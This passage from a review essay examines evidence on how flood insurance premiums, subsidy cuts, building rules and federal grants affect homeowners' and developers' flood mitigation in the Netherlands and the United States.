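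Compulsory insurance did not produce clear moral hazard. Owners without access to insurance spent 5,100 points, not significantly more than the 4,743 spent by those who had to insure. *What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* (Corcos, Pannequin and Montmarquette, 2023) returned to this question with another experiment, starting from the theoretical result that people who dislike risk treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for spending to reduce losses. The Amsterdam students behaved that way when floods were common, but the Dutch homeowners, who faced a rare flood, did not.

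The homeowners' spending also had little to do with its financial return. The researchers calculated that an insured owner with no discount would have done best to spend nothing, because the policy covered 95 percent of the damage. These owners still spent almost 5,000 points, perhaps out of caution or because they thought a responsible owner should. Those motives should have affected both groups equally, so the increase from the discount is more informative than the total.

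### What the games leave out

The stakes were very small. Students took home €12.95 on average. The computer picked one of each student's six games for payment and converted 20,000 points into €1, so spending an extra 5,000 points on protection cost 25 cents if it picked that game. One student in the whole sample could win up to €700. Only one of the 2,111 homeowners received money based on the game. Spending an extra 5,000 points would have cost that person €50, so the expected cost was about 2 cents per participant. Small stakes could bias the results in either direction because they reduce both the cost of protection and the loss from a flood.

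The discounts in the games were also much more generous than most real ones. A homeowner who spent 5,000 points earned a discount of 190 points a year, which repaid 95 percent of the cost over 25 years. The owner of the median-premium house described earlier would recover about 9 percent of the cost of raising it over the same period. The games had no annual cap to delay the saving, and a screen showed participants exactly how much each level of protection would earn.

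Participants in the games had to answer questions about the rules correctly before they could start. Real policyholders often know much less about their insurance terms. The Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017) describes American surveys in which 62 percent of respondents with homeowners' insurance did not know their deductible. The game results are therefore best read as evidence of what a discount can do when people understand it, receive it immediately and have the money to respond.

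Most of the premium increases on pre-map houses after 2012 did not depend on whether the owner had protected the house. Neither experiment tested an increase of this kind, so the large effects of a discount in the games do not apply to those increases.

### What owners say they would do for a discount

Surveys can ask about real houses and specific improvements, but respondents do not have to act on their answers. Botzen, Aerts and van den Bergh (2009), in *Willingness of homeowners to mitigate climate risk through insurance*, surveyed 509 Dutch homeowners when private insurers in the Netherlands did not cover floods. They asked owners to imagine having a flood policy, then offered a benefit in return for each of four measures.

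| Measure | Benefit | Share willing, among owners it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 20 sandbags for €20 | €5 a year off the premium | About two-thirds |
| Move the boiler upstairs when it needs replacing | €10 a year off the premium | 24% |
| Choose a tile floor when the current floor needs replacing | None, but the policy excludes damage to the current type of floor | 20% |
| Move the washing machine or dryer upstairs | €5 a year off the premium | 8% |

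The same €5 discount persuaded about two-thirds of owners to buy sandbags, but only 8 percent of those with a washing machine or dryer downstairs to move it upstairs. Another 85 percent had an upper floor but did not want to put the machines there. Inconvenience evidently mattered more than the discount. Insurers would have to offer much more than €5 to get owners to accept a measure like this, and perhaps more than the measure saves in claims.

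Botzen and colleagues offered everyone the same €5 discount, and some of the willing owners might have bought sandbags without it, so the survey cannot show how many more sandbags the discount would sell. They compared their result with Germany, where only 7 percent of households had water barriers during the 2002 Elbe flood. Part of that gap is probably due to how easy it is to say yes in a survey. But the two groups lived in different countries, and only 14 percent of German insurers rewarded voluntary protection, so the comparison does not measure how much the Dutch owners exaggerated.

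Owners also say they would pay large sums for flood protection. In a study by Botzen, Aerts and van den Bergh (2013), 52 percent of homeowners said they would spend €10,000 to raise a new house above flood level. The researchers estimated that owners would pay €35 to €45 a month more to eliminate the risk than to insure against it. If owners acted on these stated values, most would need no discount to build higher. But few households invest in protection even when it would pay for itself, as Mol and colleagues note in their homeowner study.

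More recent surveys examine how homeowners differ. In *Protecting Against Flood Impacts*, Price, Dupont and colleagues (2025) asked homeowners to choose between packages of flood insurance and home improvements. They found four groups, which preferred insurance, improvements, both or neither. An average response to a discount can hide such differences, since an owner who wants neither insurance nor improvements may ignore a discount that persuades someone else. Researchers still rely on hypothetical choices, as Giannitsos, Adamowicz and colleagues (2026) did in *Factors that influence household decision-making on property-level flood protection investment*, a study of Canadian households.

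### Why insured households often protect more

Other surveys record what owners have already done. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) found no sign of moral hazard in Germany or the United States. It used interviews with about 2,000 German households after floods on the Elbe and Danube, and with 1,698 Americans as hurricanes approached their homes.

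The Wharton Risk Center reports on a separate survey of more than 1,000 New York homeowners, taken about six months after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Of those with flood insurance, 42 percent had taken long-term measures to reduce flood damage, such as raising electrical equipment, compared with 30 percent of those without it. The insured were no more likely to make emergency preparations when a flood was imminent. At the time, FEMA gave homeowners almost no discount on premiums for such long-term measures, so lower premiums are unlikely to explain the difference.

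Caution can explain part of the link between insurance and protection, because a person who worries about floods may buy both. In the experiment with Dutch homeowners, owners who chose to buy a policy without a discount spent 31 percent more on protection than those who refused insurance (4,478 points against 3,406), although everyone in the game faced the same flood risk. When the researchers assigned insurance at random, it did not increase spending on protection, so the difference came from the kind of people who chose to insure. A survey of the owners who had a choice would therefore have wrongly suggested that insurance encourages protection.

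Experiencing a flood may have a similar effect. The New York survey found that past flood damage made owners more likely to insure, and the students in Amsterdam bought extra protection after their own virtual houses flooded. Owners may also know that their homes are at unusually high risk. Hudson and colleagues found signs that people at higher risk were more likely to insure, and they also have more reason to protect their homes.

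In New York, owners who were required to buy flood insurance were also more likely than the uninsured to have taken long-term protective measures. Caution is a poor explanation for this, since these owners had no choice about insurance. On American flood plains, the same map boundary can determine both whether a lender must require insurance and how high a new house must be. A survey will then find that insured houses are better protected even if no owner considered the premium.

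In *Riders on the Storm*, Laird, Landry and colleagues (2021) found evidence of both explanations among 670 households in coastal counties of Florida and the Gulf states. They predicted each household's insurance and hurricane protection from characteristics such as its location and its view of the risk. Households with more insurance than predicted also tended to have more protection than predicted, which suggests that some unmeasured trait such as caution affects both. But insurance requirements in high-risk areas tended to influence households' decisions most.

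The pattern varies by state. In this sample, 51 percent of the Texas households had flood insurance, compared with 28 percent in Florida, but the Texans had taken an average of 1.0 protective measures and the Floridians 2.1. Many of the measures, such as reinforced garage doors, protect against wind. Florida gives credits on wind insurance for stronger houses, while Texas makes its hurricane building code a condition of cover, so Laird and colleagues could not rule out that price affected the households they studied.

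None of these surveys compares similar owners who would save different amounts by doing the same work, which is what a test of risk-based pricing requires. Their results also may not apply to compulsory insurance. Of the 1,199 Dutch homeowners who could choose, 391 bought neither insurance nor protection. Compulsory insurance would bring such people into the market, and an insurer could not expect them to take as much care as voluntary customers.

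## What homeowners did when flood subsidies were cut

The clearest evidence from the 2012 Act concerns houses that flood repeatedly. FEMA lists a house as a severe repetitive loss property if, within ten years, it has four claims of more than $5,000 each, or at least two claims that together exceed its market value. These houses account for about 1 percent of policies but 25 to 30 percent of claim payments, so their owners have more to gain from mitigation than almost anyone. From October 2013, the Act raised their premiums by 25 percent a year.

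### Owners of houses that flood repeatedly

*Household Take-up of Subsidized Insurance* (Collier, Huber and colleagues, 2022) follows 476,627 policies that were in force in 2009. All covered single-family main homes on inland flood plains at pre-map rates, and 2,050 of the houses were on FEMA's list. FEMA charged listed and unlisted houses the same rates until October 2013, so the unlisted houses serve as a comparison group.

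The two groups renewed at similar rates before the Act passed. In the year from October 2012, owners of listed houses were 17 percentage points less likely to renew than owners in the comparison group, and the gap was 18 points the following year. Collier and colleagues calculate that 27 percent of owners of listed houses cancelled because of the reform. They use a gap of 22 points for the second year, although their results show 18, which would give about 25 percent. After two renewals, about 38 percent of owners of listed houses still had their policies, compared with about 62 percent of owners in the comparison group.

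Most of the owners who left gave up insurance that cost less than their expected claims. In 2009, the average listed house had a 14 percent chance of a claim each year, and the average claim was about $40,000. That implies expected claims of roughly $5,600 a year, compared with an average premium of $1,119. Collier and colleagues estimate that 91 percent of these owners paid less than their expected claims. With increases of 25 percent a year, the average premium would have taken more than seven years to reach $5,600.

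From August 2013, FEMA sent each owner a letter about 45 days before their policy expired, explaining that they had been paying a subsidised rate and that the increases would stop once they reached the full-risk premium. Owners who dropped their coverage would have to pay the full-risk premium if they bought it again.

Price alone does not explain when owners cancelled their insurance. About half of the effect came in the year from October 2012, when owners of listed and unlisted houses still paid the same rates. By late 2014, owners of listed houses were no more likely to cancel than other owners, although their premiums kept rising, reaching an average of $3,771 in 2018, 88 percent above the comparison group's. That owners did not respond to these later increases is weaker evidence than the early cancellations, because those most likely to cancel had already done so and the 2014 Act was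 raising the comparison group's premiums too.

Collier and colleagues think news coverage explains the timing better. They found 185 articles about the reform, some quoting owners who feared premiums of $10,000 a year or politicians who described constituents in tears. Cancellations rose and fell with the number of articles, after a short delay. Owners may have concluded from the coverage that the insurance was becoming a bad deal, despite FEMA's letter. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern does not prove their explanation.

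Paperwork could also have contributed to the early cancellations. From October 2012, FEMA required insurance agents to update their records on listed houses at renewal, including photographs of the front and rear. Collier and colleagues mention this rule but do not discuss it as a possible cause. Even if the rule explained the whole first-year effect, the second-year effect alone would have led about 15 percent of the owners to cancel.

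### Whether those owners protected their houses instead

Owners who cancelled their insurance might have spent the savings on mitigation. Collier and colleagues checked this with a federal list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, that recorded the condition of repeatedly flooded houses as of May 2018. They matched it to 656 houses that had insurance in the 2012 fiscal year, and compared those still insured in 2015 with those that were not.

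| Condition in May 2018 | Uninsured in 2015 (462 houses) | Insured in 2015 (194 houses) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised to or above the base flood elevation | 17% | 5% |
| Replaced by a raised or flood-proofed building | 4% | 2% |
| Bought and demolished under a programme | 2% | 1% |
| Demolished without a federal purchase | 1% | 0% |
| No mitigation | 76% | 92% |

By 2018, 24 percent of the uninsured group had some form of mitigation, compared with 8 percent of the insured group. Collier and colleagues calculate from this 16-point difference that switching from insurance to mitigation could explain at most 42 percent of the cancellations caused by the reform, which they call a generous upper bound.

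The list records each house's condition but not when the work took place. An owner who raised a house in 2008 and dropped the policy in 2013, because the house now seemed safe, would look the same as one who cancelled first and then raised the house. An owner who demolished a house would also no longer need to insure it. Most importantly, the researchers had no mitigation figures for houses outside FEMA's list, so they could compare changes in renewals between the two groups but not changes in mitigation.

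Across both groups in the table, about 19 percent of the houses had some mitigation by 2018, and about 13 percent had been raised. The reform might have prompted much of this work or none of it. Collier and colleagues do not report who paid for it, and grants may have covered some of the cost.

The 2022 figures are weak evidence that some households reduced their flood risk when they dropped insurance. However, Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, cite a 2023 version of the study and say there is no evidence that households do this.

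Gourevitch and colleagues also cite the 2023 version as finding that about a third of the owners who did not renew had sold their homes, and that the buyers were less likely to insure. The sellers may have moved somewhere safer, but the houses they sold were still in the same place.

### House prices, sales and mortgages

*Flood Insurance Reforms, Housing Market Dynamics, and Adaptation to Climate Risks* (Hennighausen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider group of houses. It compares houses affected by the 2012 and 2014 reforms with similar houses that were not. The reforms raised the relative price of flood insurance by 14.3 percent and reduced demand for it by 8.2 percent. House prices fell by 4.2 percent and the number of sales by 2.3 percent.

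These results imply that each 10 percent increase in the price of insurance reduced demand by about 6 percent. At that rate, a 25 percent increase would reduce demand by about 14 percent, well below the 25 percent drop among owners of repeatedly flooded houses. This is another sign that something besides price reduced those owners' demand, although they may also have been unusually sensitive to price. None of the four results from Hennighausen and colleagues measures whether anyone made a house safer.

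Estimates of the effect on house prices vary. Ge, Lam and Lewis (2025), in *The Effect of Insurance Premiums on the Housing Market and Climate Risk*, used more than 4 million sales between 2009 and 2018 and found that prices fell by about 2 percent. They measured how the price gap between houses built before and after the first local flood map changed inside the high-risk zone, compared with outside it. This removes any change in the price of older houses that occurred both inside and outside the zone.

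Ge, Lam and Lewis cite three other studies that found no clear effect. Bakkensen and Barrage found none, nor did Hino and Burke, and Gibson and Mullins found a fall too small to distinguish from chance. These studies compared all high-risk houses with low-risk ones. But premiums for high-risk houses as a group did not rise faster than other premiums until 2016, so the comparison had little chance of detecting an effect. The studies that separate pre-map houses from newer ones are more convincing.

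House prices also seem to have fallen too much for higher premiums alone to explain. Houses that cost an average of $527,000 to rebuild lost about $25,000 in value, while the next most expensive group to rebuild lost about $11,000. Both groups had around $230,000 of building cover, because an NFIP policy pays at most $250,000. The difference in losses remained when Ge, Lam and Lewis accounted for local incomes and several measures of flood risk. They conclude that the reform made buyers more worried about flood damage that insurance would not cover.

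Houses with high premiums sell for less, which could give owners another reason to invest in mitigation, because they might recover some of the cost when they sell. Among houses not threatened by rising seas, each extra dollar of yearly premium in 2018 was associated with a price about $37 lower. If the same relationship held in reverse, the $386 yearly saving in the earlier example would add about $14,000 to the value of the house. Among houses exposed to rising seas, the price difference was $152 per dollar of premium, so the same saving would add about $59,000. Ge, Lam and Lewis say that both ratios exaggerate the effect of premiums, partly because buyers expected further increases. Even these high estimates are well below the $107,000 average federal cost of raising a house.

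The reform also made buyers of the affected houses 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points less likely to take out a mortgage. Lenders consider flood premiums when deciding how much to lend, so some buyers may have been unable to borrow enough. Others may have preferred to pay cash, which frees them from the requirement to buy flood insurance.

### Rebuilding after the 2012 reform

Ge, Lam and Lewis also measured rebuilding, one way owners can make their property safer. They counted rebuilt houses using building permits, demolition permits and tax records. Across their whole sample, owners rebuilt about 326 of every million houses a year. The reform raised the rate among pre-map houses in the high-risk zone by 138 per million a year, equal to 42 percent of the sample average.

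The percentage increase is large because rebuilding is rare. At this pace, the reform would lead to about one extra rebuild for every 700 houses over ten years. Each rebuilt house could become much safer, since new buildings in the high-risk zone must meet the minimum height, but the records do not include floor heights before or after the work.

The subsidy may have discouraged rebuilding because it depended on the age of the building. An owner who replaced an old house lost the subsidized rate, even if the new house was less likely to flood. As the reform raised that rate, owners had less to lose by rebuilding. An insurer could therefore encourage safer replacements simply by ending a discount that applies only to old buildings.

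Hurricane Sandy might explain the increase in rebuilding instead. It hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, shortly before the reform took effect, and probably did more damage to older houses in low-lying areas than to newer, higher ones. The increase was more than 2.5 times as large where storm surge was a threat, but one would expect that whether the premiums or the storm caused it. Ge, Lam and Lewis show that their house-price result holds without those two states, but they don't describe a similar check in their discussion of rebuilding.

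### Take-up after Risk Rating 2.0

Risk Rating 2.0 changed prices for almost every NFIP policyholder. Gourevitch and colleagues grouped ZIP codes by the percentage increase needed to bring the typical premium to the full-risk level. They compared areas facing large increases with areas facing increases of at most 8 percent, taking account of local events such as floods. The table shows how much the number of policies fell in the first group relative to the second. The overall figures are for October 2024, and the income figures are averages for May to October 2024.

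| Increase needed to reach the full-risk premium | New policies, overall | New, poorest areas | New, richest areas | Existing policies, overall | Existing, poorest areas | Existing, richest areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −25% | −7% | −5% | −9% | −6% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −46% | −18% | −9% | −12% | −8% |
| Over 94% | −39% | −60% | −32% | −13% | −17% | −10% |

Existing policies probably fell by less than new ones largely because the annual cap protects only existing customers. By October 2024, the decline in new policies seemed to have levelled off, but the number of existing policies was still falling. Gourevitch and colleagues report that Ortega and Petkov (2025), who studied the same reform earlier, also found that demand fell as prices rose.

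Some of these customers may have moved to private insurers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the number of residential NFIP policies fell by 224,000, while private policies that could replace them rose by 75,000. Even if every new private policy replaced an NFIP policy, switching would account for only a third of the national decline. Some of the new private policies may have gone to people who previously had no flood insurance.

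Lee's *Homeowners Responses to the New Price of Flood Insurance* found smaller changes. Two years after the reform, take-up was 4.7 percent lower than Lee would have expected without it in areas where premiums rose, and 6.5 percent higher in areas where they fell substantially. Lee found no significant effect on new policies. One likely reason is that Lee grouped areas by the projected change in existing customers' premiums, which the annual cap limits. New customers in the same areas could face much larger increases.

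The two studies also differ on whether the duty to insure keeps people insured. Lee found that premium changes affected renewals only outside the high-risk zone, which suggests that the insurance requirement for mortgages kept people insured inside it. Gourevitch and colleagues found no clear difference between the zones and suggest that lenders may not be enforcing the requirement consistently. If they are right, a legal requirement to insure may not stop people from dropping their insurance when premiums rise.

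Most existing policyholders kept their insurance and paid more. Even in the areas facing the largest increases, the number of existing policies fell by only 13 percent relative to the comparison areas. Policyholders who stayed can still earn a discount for mitigation, so their behaviour is the best test of risk-based pricing. Neither Gourevitch and colleagues nor Lee measured whether these policyholders made their houses safer.

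Ge, Lam and Lewis cite Mulder and Kousky's finding that the new method also lowered premiums for 40 percent of pre-map policies in the high-risk zone. Many owners with supposedly subsidised rates had therefore been paying more than the new estimate of their risk.

### Why researchers rarely see mitigation

FEMA's public data on flood insurance policies are good for counting policies but poor for tracking mitigation, because they omit addresses and do not identify individual houses from one year to the next. An owner who drops the insurance and then raises the house also disappears from the data before the work begins. Sales records cover uninsured houses too, but the ones that Ge, Lam and Lewis used do not include floor heights.

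If a study finds fewer policies and reports no mitigation, its data may not have captured the mitigation that took place. Raising a house has low returns, so it is unlikely that many owners did it. But some may have installed flood openings or moved electrical equipment, and neither rebuilding permits nor policy counts would show how many did.

### Retrofits and premiums in Florida

Florida has better records because state law requires insurers to give discounts for protection against hurricanes. Ge, Kalda and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Adaptation*, examined more than 18 million records from 2002 to 2023 from Citizens, the state's insurer for homeowners who cannot find affordable private cover. The records show whether houses had features such as stronger roof attachments, an extra waterproof layer or windows that resist flying debris.

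A premium increase can make an upgrade both more worthwhile and harder to afford. The discounts are percentages of the premium, so a 20 percent discount, for example, saves $400 a year on a $2,000 premium and $600 on a $3,000 premium. But the owner paying $3,000 also has $1,000 less to spend on the work.

The researchers relied on rate changes that Citizens applies to whole areas on particular dates. Two houses in the same ZIP code can face different increases because one policy renews a month before the other. Simply comparing premiums and upgrades would be misleading, because a worn roof can raise the premium and its owner will probably replace it soon anyway.

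On average, the premium increases had no statistically significant effect on upgrades over the following year, and most of the estimates were negative. But the effect varied with local house prices and house size. For a house of average size in an area with average prices, higher premiums led to fewer upgrades. The effect was more positive in areas with more expensive homes and for smaller houses, which cost less to upgrade.

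These results are a better test of risk-based pricing than the increases on pre-map houses after 2012, because the saving from an upgrade grew with the premium. Ge, Kalda and colleagues estimate that better roof-to-wall attachments cost about $2,600 for a typical 1,500-square-foot house, and that the average owner would recover this through lower premiums over the life of the roof. That is a much better return than most owners get from flood insurance discounts for raising a house, but higher premiums did not clearly increase upgrades overall.

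The study could have missed slower responses, because it covered only the year after each increase and owners often wait until a roof wears out before replacing it. When the researchers compared houses across a whole year instead of within a quarter, higher premiums appeared to increase five of the six measures of protection. They distrust this result because a growing fear of hurricanes late in the year could lead to both higher premiums and more upgrades.

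### Whether lack of money explains the weak response

Rickard found that insurance grew about fourteen times as much as home elevation, but this followed a rise in perceived flood risk, not a subsidy cut. Greater awareness of risk makes insurance more attractive, but a higher premium might lead the same owner to drop the policy.

The figure shows how reluctant people are to raise their homes even when they worry about floods. The borrowing limits in Rickard's model explain only part of this reluctance.

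The other studies give mixed support to this explanation. Under Risk Rating 2.0, take-up fell most in poorer areas, and in Florida the owners who responded best to higher premiums lived in areas with expensive homes. But Collier and colleagues found that owners of repeatedly flooded houses were about equally likely to cancel in richer and poorer areas. Owners short of money could also have kept some insurance by lowering their coverage limits, but few did in the first two years. All three studies used average incomes or house prices for an area, which are a poor measure of how much cash an individual owner had.

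If lack of money is the main obstacle, a higher premium can leave owners with less to pay for the work, even when it accurately reflects their risk. A loan might then help them more than it helped the Amsterdam students, who had savings to spare. But loans would do little for owners who find the work too disruptive, doubt the discount will last or expect to move soon.

*Prospects and Challenges of Risk-Based Insurance Pricing for Disaster Adaptation* (Weill and Gourevitch) identifies two obstacles that would remain even if owners had plenty of money. First, insurance contracts usually last one year, while a raised foundation may last for decades, so owners have to guess what future insurers will charge. Second, some of the most useful protection, such as levees and public drains, requires a whole community to act, so even an accurate premium gives an individual owner little incentive to build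 it.

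## New construction, and how building rules and grants compare with price

Higher flood premiums have had a clearer effect on new construction than on existing houses. If the premium on one plot is high, a developer can build on another, which costs far less than raising a finished house. Risk Rating 2.0 is a good test of this because the annual cap on premium increases does not apply to buyers of new houses.

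### Building in Florida and North Carolina after 2021

Fabian used tax records for every plot in Florida and in the 47 North Carolina counties with usable construction dates. The study covers plots that were empty in 2015, suitable for building and within a mile of a flood zone. For each plot, Fabian calculated the premium for a one-storey house with no basement twice, once from FEMA's April 2021 rating manual and once from the technical documents for the new method. Fabian then averaged these premiums over small census areas, splitting any area that the flood-plain boundary crossed, and measured the share of empty plots that developers built on each year.

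| Result | North Carolina | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Empty plots built on each year in comparison areas | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Change in building where premiums changed a lot in either direction | −27% | −10% |
| Change where premiums rose a lot | −36% | −14% |
| Change where premiums fell a lot | No clear effect | +13% |
| Change for each 1% rise in the premium (the elasticity) | −0.32% | −0.11% |

The 27 percent fall in North Carolina means developers built on about 40 of every 1,000 empty plots each year instead of 55. A newer statistical method, designed for price changes of many different sizes, gives slightly smaller elasticities, −0.24 and −0.08.

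Premiums also changed in the comparison areas. Fabian counted a change as large only if it exceeded the median for that kind of area. On Florida's flood plains, the premium had to more than double or fall by more than half. The results held with a much lower threshold, a rise of about 35 percent.

The Florida result for premium cuts is doubtful because building in the areas with cuts was already gaining on the comparison areas before the reform, and it did not clearly increase afterwards. The timing weakens the North Carolina result, since most of the fall came in 2023, the last year of the data. When Fabian allowed the areas with large premium changes to follow their own steady trend, the estimated fall in North Carolina shrank to 6 percent and became less precise. The estimated fall in Florida remained under the same test. However, Fabian reports an immediate response in Florida, and the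 new prices began only in October 2021. Houses take months to plan and build, so either developers anticipated the change or something else contributed to the fall.

The estimates may also exaggerate the drop in total building. If a developer moves a planned house from an area with a large premium increase to a comparison area, one area loses a house and the other gains one, so the gap between them grows by two houses while the total stays the same. Such a move still improves safety if the second plot is less likely to flood.

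In Florida, developers who still built where premiums had risen put more homes and more floor space on each plot. Fabian suggests they built upwards to spread the cost of insurance. The value of property at risk may therefore have fallen by less than the number of new buildings did.

### Whether buyers responded to the cost or to the warning

Fabian argues that the new premiums worked differently in the two states. In Florida, new construction fell more on the flood plain and in areas with many second homes, and the fall did not depend on an area's experience of hurricanes. Fabian concludes that buyers there already knew the risk and were willing to take it only while insurance was cheap. This is moral hazard in the choice of where to build, and the higher price reduced it.

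In North Carolina, the whole fall in building came from outside the flood plain, where lenders do not have to require insurance. It was concentrated in places with few flood policies and little experience of hurricanes. Fabian attributes this to people learning from the new premium about a risk they had not known about. The size of the response supports this explanation. A 10 percent rise in the median full-risk premium of $1,288 would add $129 a year, a small part of the cost of owning a new house, yet the North Carolina elasticity implies that it would reduce building by about 3 percent. Buyers may have treated the premium as a warning about damage that insurance would not fully cover.

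These explanations rest on comparisons between types of area, which Fabian acknowledges cannot fully separate the two effects. In North Carolina, building on the flood plain itself also rose by about the same percentage as it fell elsewhere. Some developers may have moved from the edge of the flood plain onto it, where the premium had changed less or even fallen. If so, the reform could have reduced building in the state without reducing flood damage much.

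If a premium works mainly as a warning, a government could warn people directly. Lee (2024) studied laws that require home sellers to disclose flood risk. The laws reduced the population of high-risk areas and cut the probability of flood damage by 31 percent, without changing anyone's premium.

### What happened when subsidised insurance arrived

If accurate prices discourage building in risky places, cheap insurance should attract people to them. Peralta and Scott (2023), in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, tested this using the timing of flood maps. Many towns first received a rudimentary map that gave them access to only a small amount of cover, now $35,000 for a single-family house. They could buy the full amount, now $250,000, only after FEMA completed a detailed map. FEMA completed these maps in no consistent order, and some towns waited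 decades, so Peralta and Scott could compare counties that received their maps at different times between 1990 and 2011.

Full access to the programme increased the population by 4 to 5 percent. The increase was about 5 percentage points larger for each standard deviation (a typical difference between counties) in how often a county had flooded. Most of the population growth came from residents who would otherwise have left. The evidence that newcomers moved in was weaker.

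The data, drawn from tax returns, show which county people lived in but not whether their homes stood on a flood plain. Joining the programme also brought building rules, better information about floods and continued access to disaster aid, so Peralta and Scott measured the combined effect of these and the insurance. They cite a study of Florida by Browne and colleagues that found the opposite. After Florida's coastal counties joined, construction shifted from them to inland counties, perhaps because the building rules cost developers more than the cheap insurance was worth to buyers.

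Some extra building in risky places may be worth accepting to keep more people insured. Gruber and Solomon (2026), in *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, estimate that the benefits of subsidised premiums significantly outweigh the cost of the moral hazard. Subsidies keep people insured, which saves the government money on disaster aid, and they protect owners from a sudden rise in premiums when estimates of the risk change. Gruber and Solomon put the best subsidy at 52 percent, close to the level before Risk Rating 2.0. Their conclusion is compatible with Fabian's evidence that prices affect building, but they dispute whether that effect justifies charging everyone the full price.

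### Why houses not yet built respond more

Suppose the premium rises by $1,000 a year on one plot and stays the same on another a mile away. A developer can avoid the whole increase by building on the second plot. Someone who already owns a house on the first plot can avoid only the amount that mitigation would take off the premium, and must pay for the work first.

Safety features are also much cheaper to include at the start than to add later. *Efficient Adaptation to Flood Risk* (Hovekamp and Wagner, 2023) estimates that building a house above flood level adds about $5,000 to its cost. The paper uses a conservative figure of $40,000 for raising the house later, and the average federal cost given earlier is $107,000.

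Rebuilding falls between the two cases, because an owner who has already decided to replace a house can raise the new one cheaply. This may help explain why Ge, Lam and Lewis found more rebuilding after the 2012 reform. They suggest that some owners reduced their cover when it became more expensive and so had more to lose in the next flood, while others took the danger more seriously because their premiums rose.

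A strong response from developers reduces total damage only slowly, because most of the houses that will flood over the next few decades already exist. In Fabian's data, even the larger North Carolina effect is only 15 fewer houses a year per 1,000 empty plots.

### How much elevation rules reduce damage

The elevation rule for new houses on the flood plain applies whatever the premium. Hovekamp and Wagner measured the rule's effect using about 12 million yearly records of insured main homes in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states from 2001 to 2017. They compared houses built in the same decade and ZIP code that went through floods of similar severity. Only those built after their town's first flood map had to meet the rule.

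Claims were about 30 percent lower for houses that had to meet the rule. This comparison is more careful than those behind the earlier figures of 16 and 65 percent, and its result is close to the 30 percent premium reduction that FEMA estimated for raising a house to one foot above flood level. The records show which houses had to be elevated but not their actual heights. If some of the older houses also stood above flood level, elevation itself reduces damage by more than 30 percent.

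Hovekamp and Wagner conclude that in the riskiest areas the rule saves about twice its cost over a house's lifetime, but that the typical owner, who moves after 16 years, does not recover the cost. The second conclusion is questionable. They put the average saving over those 16 years at about $530, but their main estimate, $2.21 a year for every $1,000 of cover, implies a saving of about $530 *a year* for a house with $240,000 of cover. At that rate, the owner of a new house would recover the $5,000 cost in under ten years, but recovering the $40,000 cost of raising an existing house would take about 75 years.

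Even if elevating a house saves more than it costs, builders may not do it voluntarily. Ostriker and Russo (2022), in *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets*, found that the elevation requirement increased the share of new houses in Florida's flood zones that were elevated by 27 percentage points. Buyers did not pay more for the reduction in risk, so a builder who elevated a house without the requirement would not have recovered the cost through a higher sale price.

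Ostriker and Russo also measured whether the rules kept houses off the flood plain. They digitised the first flood maps of 11 Florida counties, drawn around 1980, and compared land just inside the old boundaries with land just outside. The early maps were so imprecise that land on both sides faced similar risks, and they confirmed that people had used it in similar ways before the maps appeared. By the 2010s, land just inside the boundary had 9 percent less development than land just outside. In a later summary of the work, they put the reduction in new flood-plain development at almost a fifth.

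In a model of Florida's housing market, the rules cut expected flood damage from new houses by an estimated 60 percent. About a quarter of the reduction came from building in safer places, and the rest came from elevating houses. The boundary comparison is convincing, but it cannot isolate the effect of the elevation rule, because mortgage borrowers inside the boundary were also required to buy flood insurance, and the average premium there was $855 a year, compared with $435 outside.

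Ostriker and Russo estimate that elevation adds 25 percent to the cost of construction. On a house that costs $200,000 to build, that would be $50,000, ten times Hovekamp and Wagner's estimate of $5,000. Ostriker and Russo infer the cost from how developers behaved at the boundary, so their figure may include permits, delays and anything else that makes regulated land less attractive, while Hovekamp and Wagner use engineering estimates of the building work alone. The rule seems well worth its cost at $5,000, but at $50,000 it would cost more than it saves on many plots.

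### Federal grants for existing houses

Elevation rules do little for old houses unless the owner rebuilds or makes major improvements. For these houses, FEMA relies mainly on grants to states and towns, which either raise a house or buy and demolish it. Cackley reported the totals for 1989 to 2025.

| Method | Properties | Average federal cost, 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and demolition | 69,415 | $136,000 |
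| Elevation | 22,039 | $107,000 |

Grants have therefore paid to raise about 600 houses a year across the country. Demolishing a house costs only slightly more than raising it and removes the risk completely, but it also removes a home. Both make financial sense only where floods are frequent. Collier and colleagues' figures for the repeatedly flooded houses on FEMA's list imply expected claims of about $5,600 a year per house. At that rate, the avoided claims would cover the average federal cost of demolishing a house after about 24 years. If raising a house cut claims by 30 percent, recovering the cost would take about 64 years. The 64-year estimate is probably too high, because a house that floods this often may gain more than average from being raised.

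Counts of completed projects also overstate what the grants achieved, because some owners would have rebuilt higher or abandoned the house without a grant. Cackley's figures include no comparison group, so we can't tell how many. Still, grants are tied to the work much more directly than premium increases are, because FEMA pays only for the project itself.

The grants have not kept up with the number of repeatedly flooded properties. By 2025 they had funded mitigation for 12,972 of them, but the number without any mitigation rose from about 131,000 in 2009 to 227,000 in 2026. Buying out a house typically takes at least two or three years, and by then many owners have repaired it and want to stay. After Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, FEMA had approved 82 buyouts in North Carolina by February 2026, and more than 575 applications were still waiting.

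Owners can refuse to take part, and grants usually require a quarter of the cost to come from other sources, which discourages both towns and households. Flood insurance also pays up to $30,000 towards meeting the elevation standard after a flood causes damage worth more than half the house's value. Hovekamp and Wagner note that even with this help, very few owners raise their houses after a flood, or even after several. The ten insurance associations, consumer groups and state regulators surveyed for GAO's *Homeowners Insurance* (2026) nevertheless preferred help with mitigation, such as tax credits, to the other federal options.

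### Discounts for towns

The community discounts described earlier come from FEMA's Community Rating System, which extends risk-based pricing to whole towns. A town earns points for measures such as raising the ground on its flood plain or putting its flood maps online, and the points determine the size of the discount. The discounts could in principle encourage shared protection such as drains and levees.

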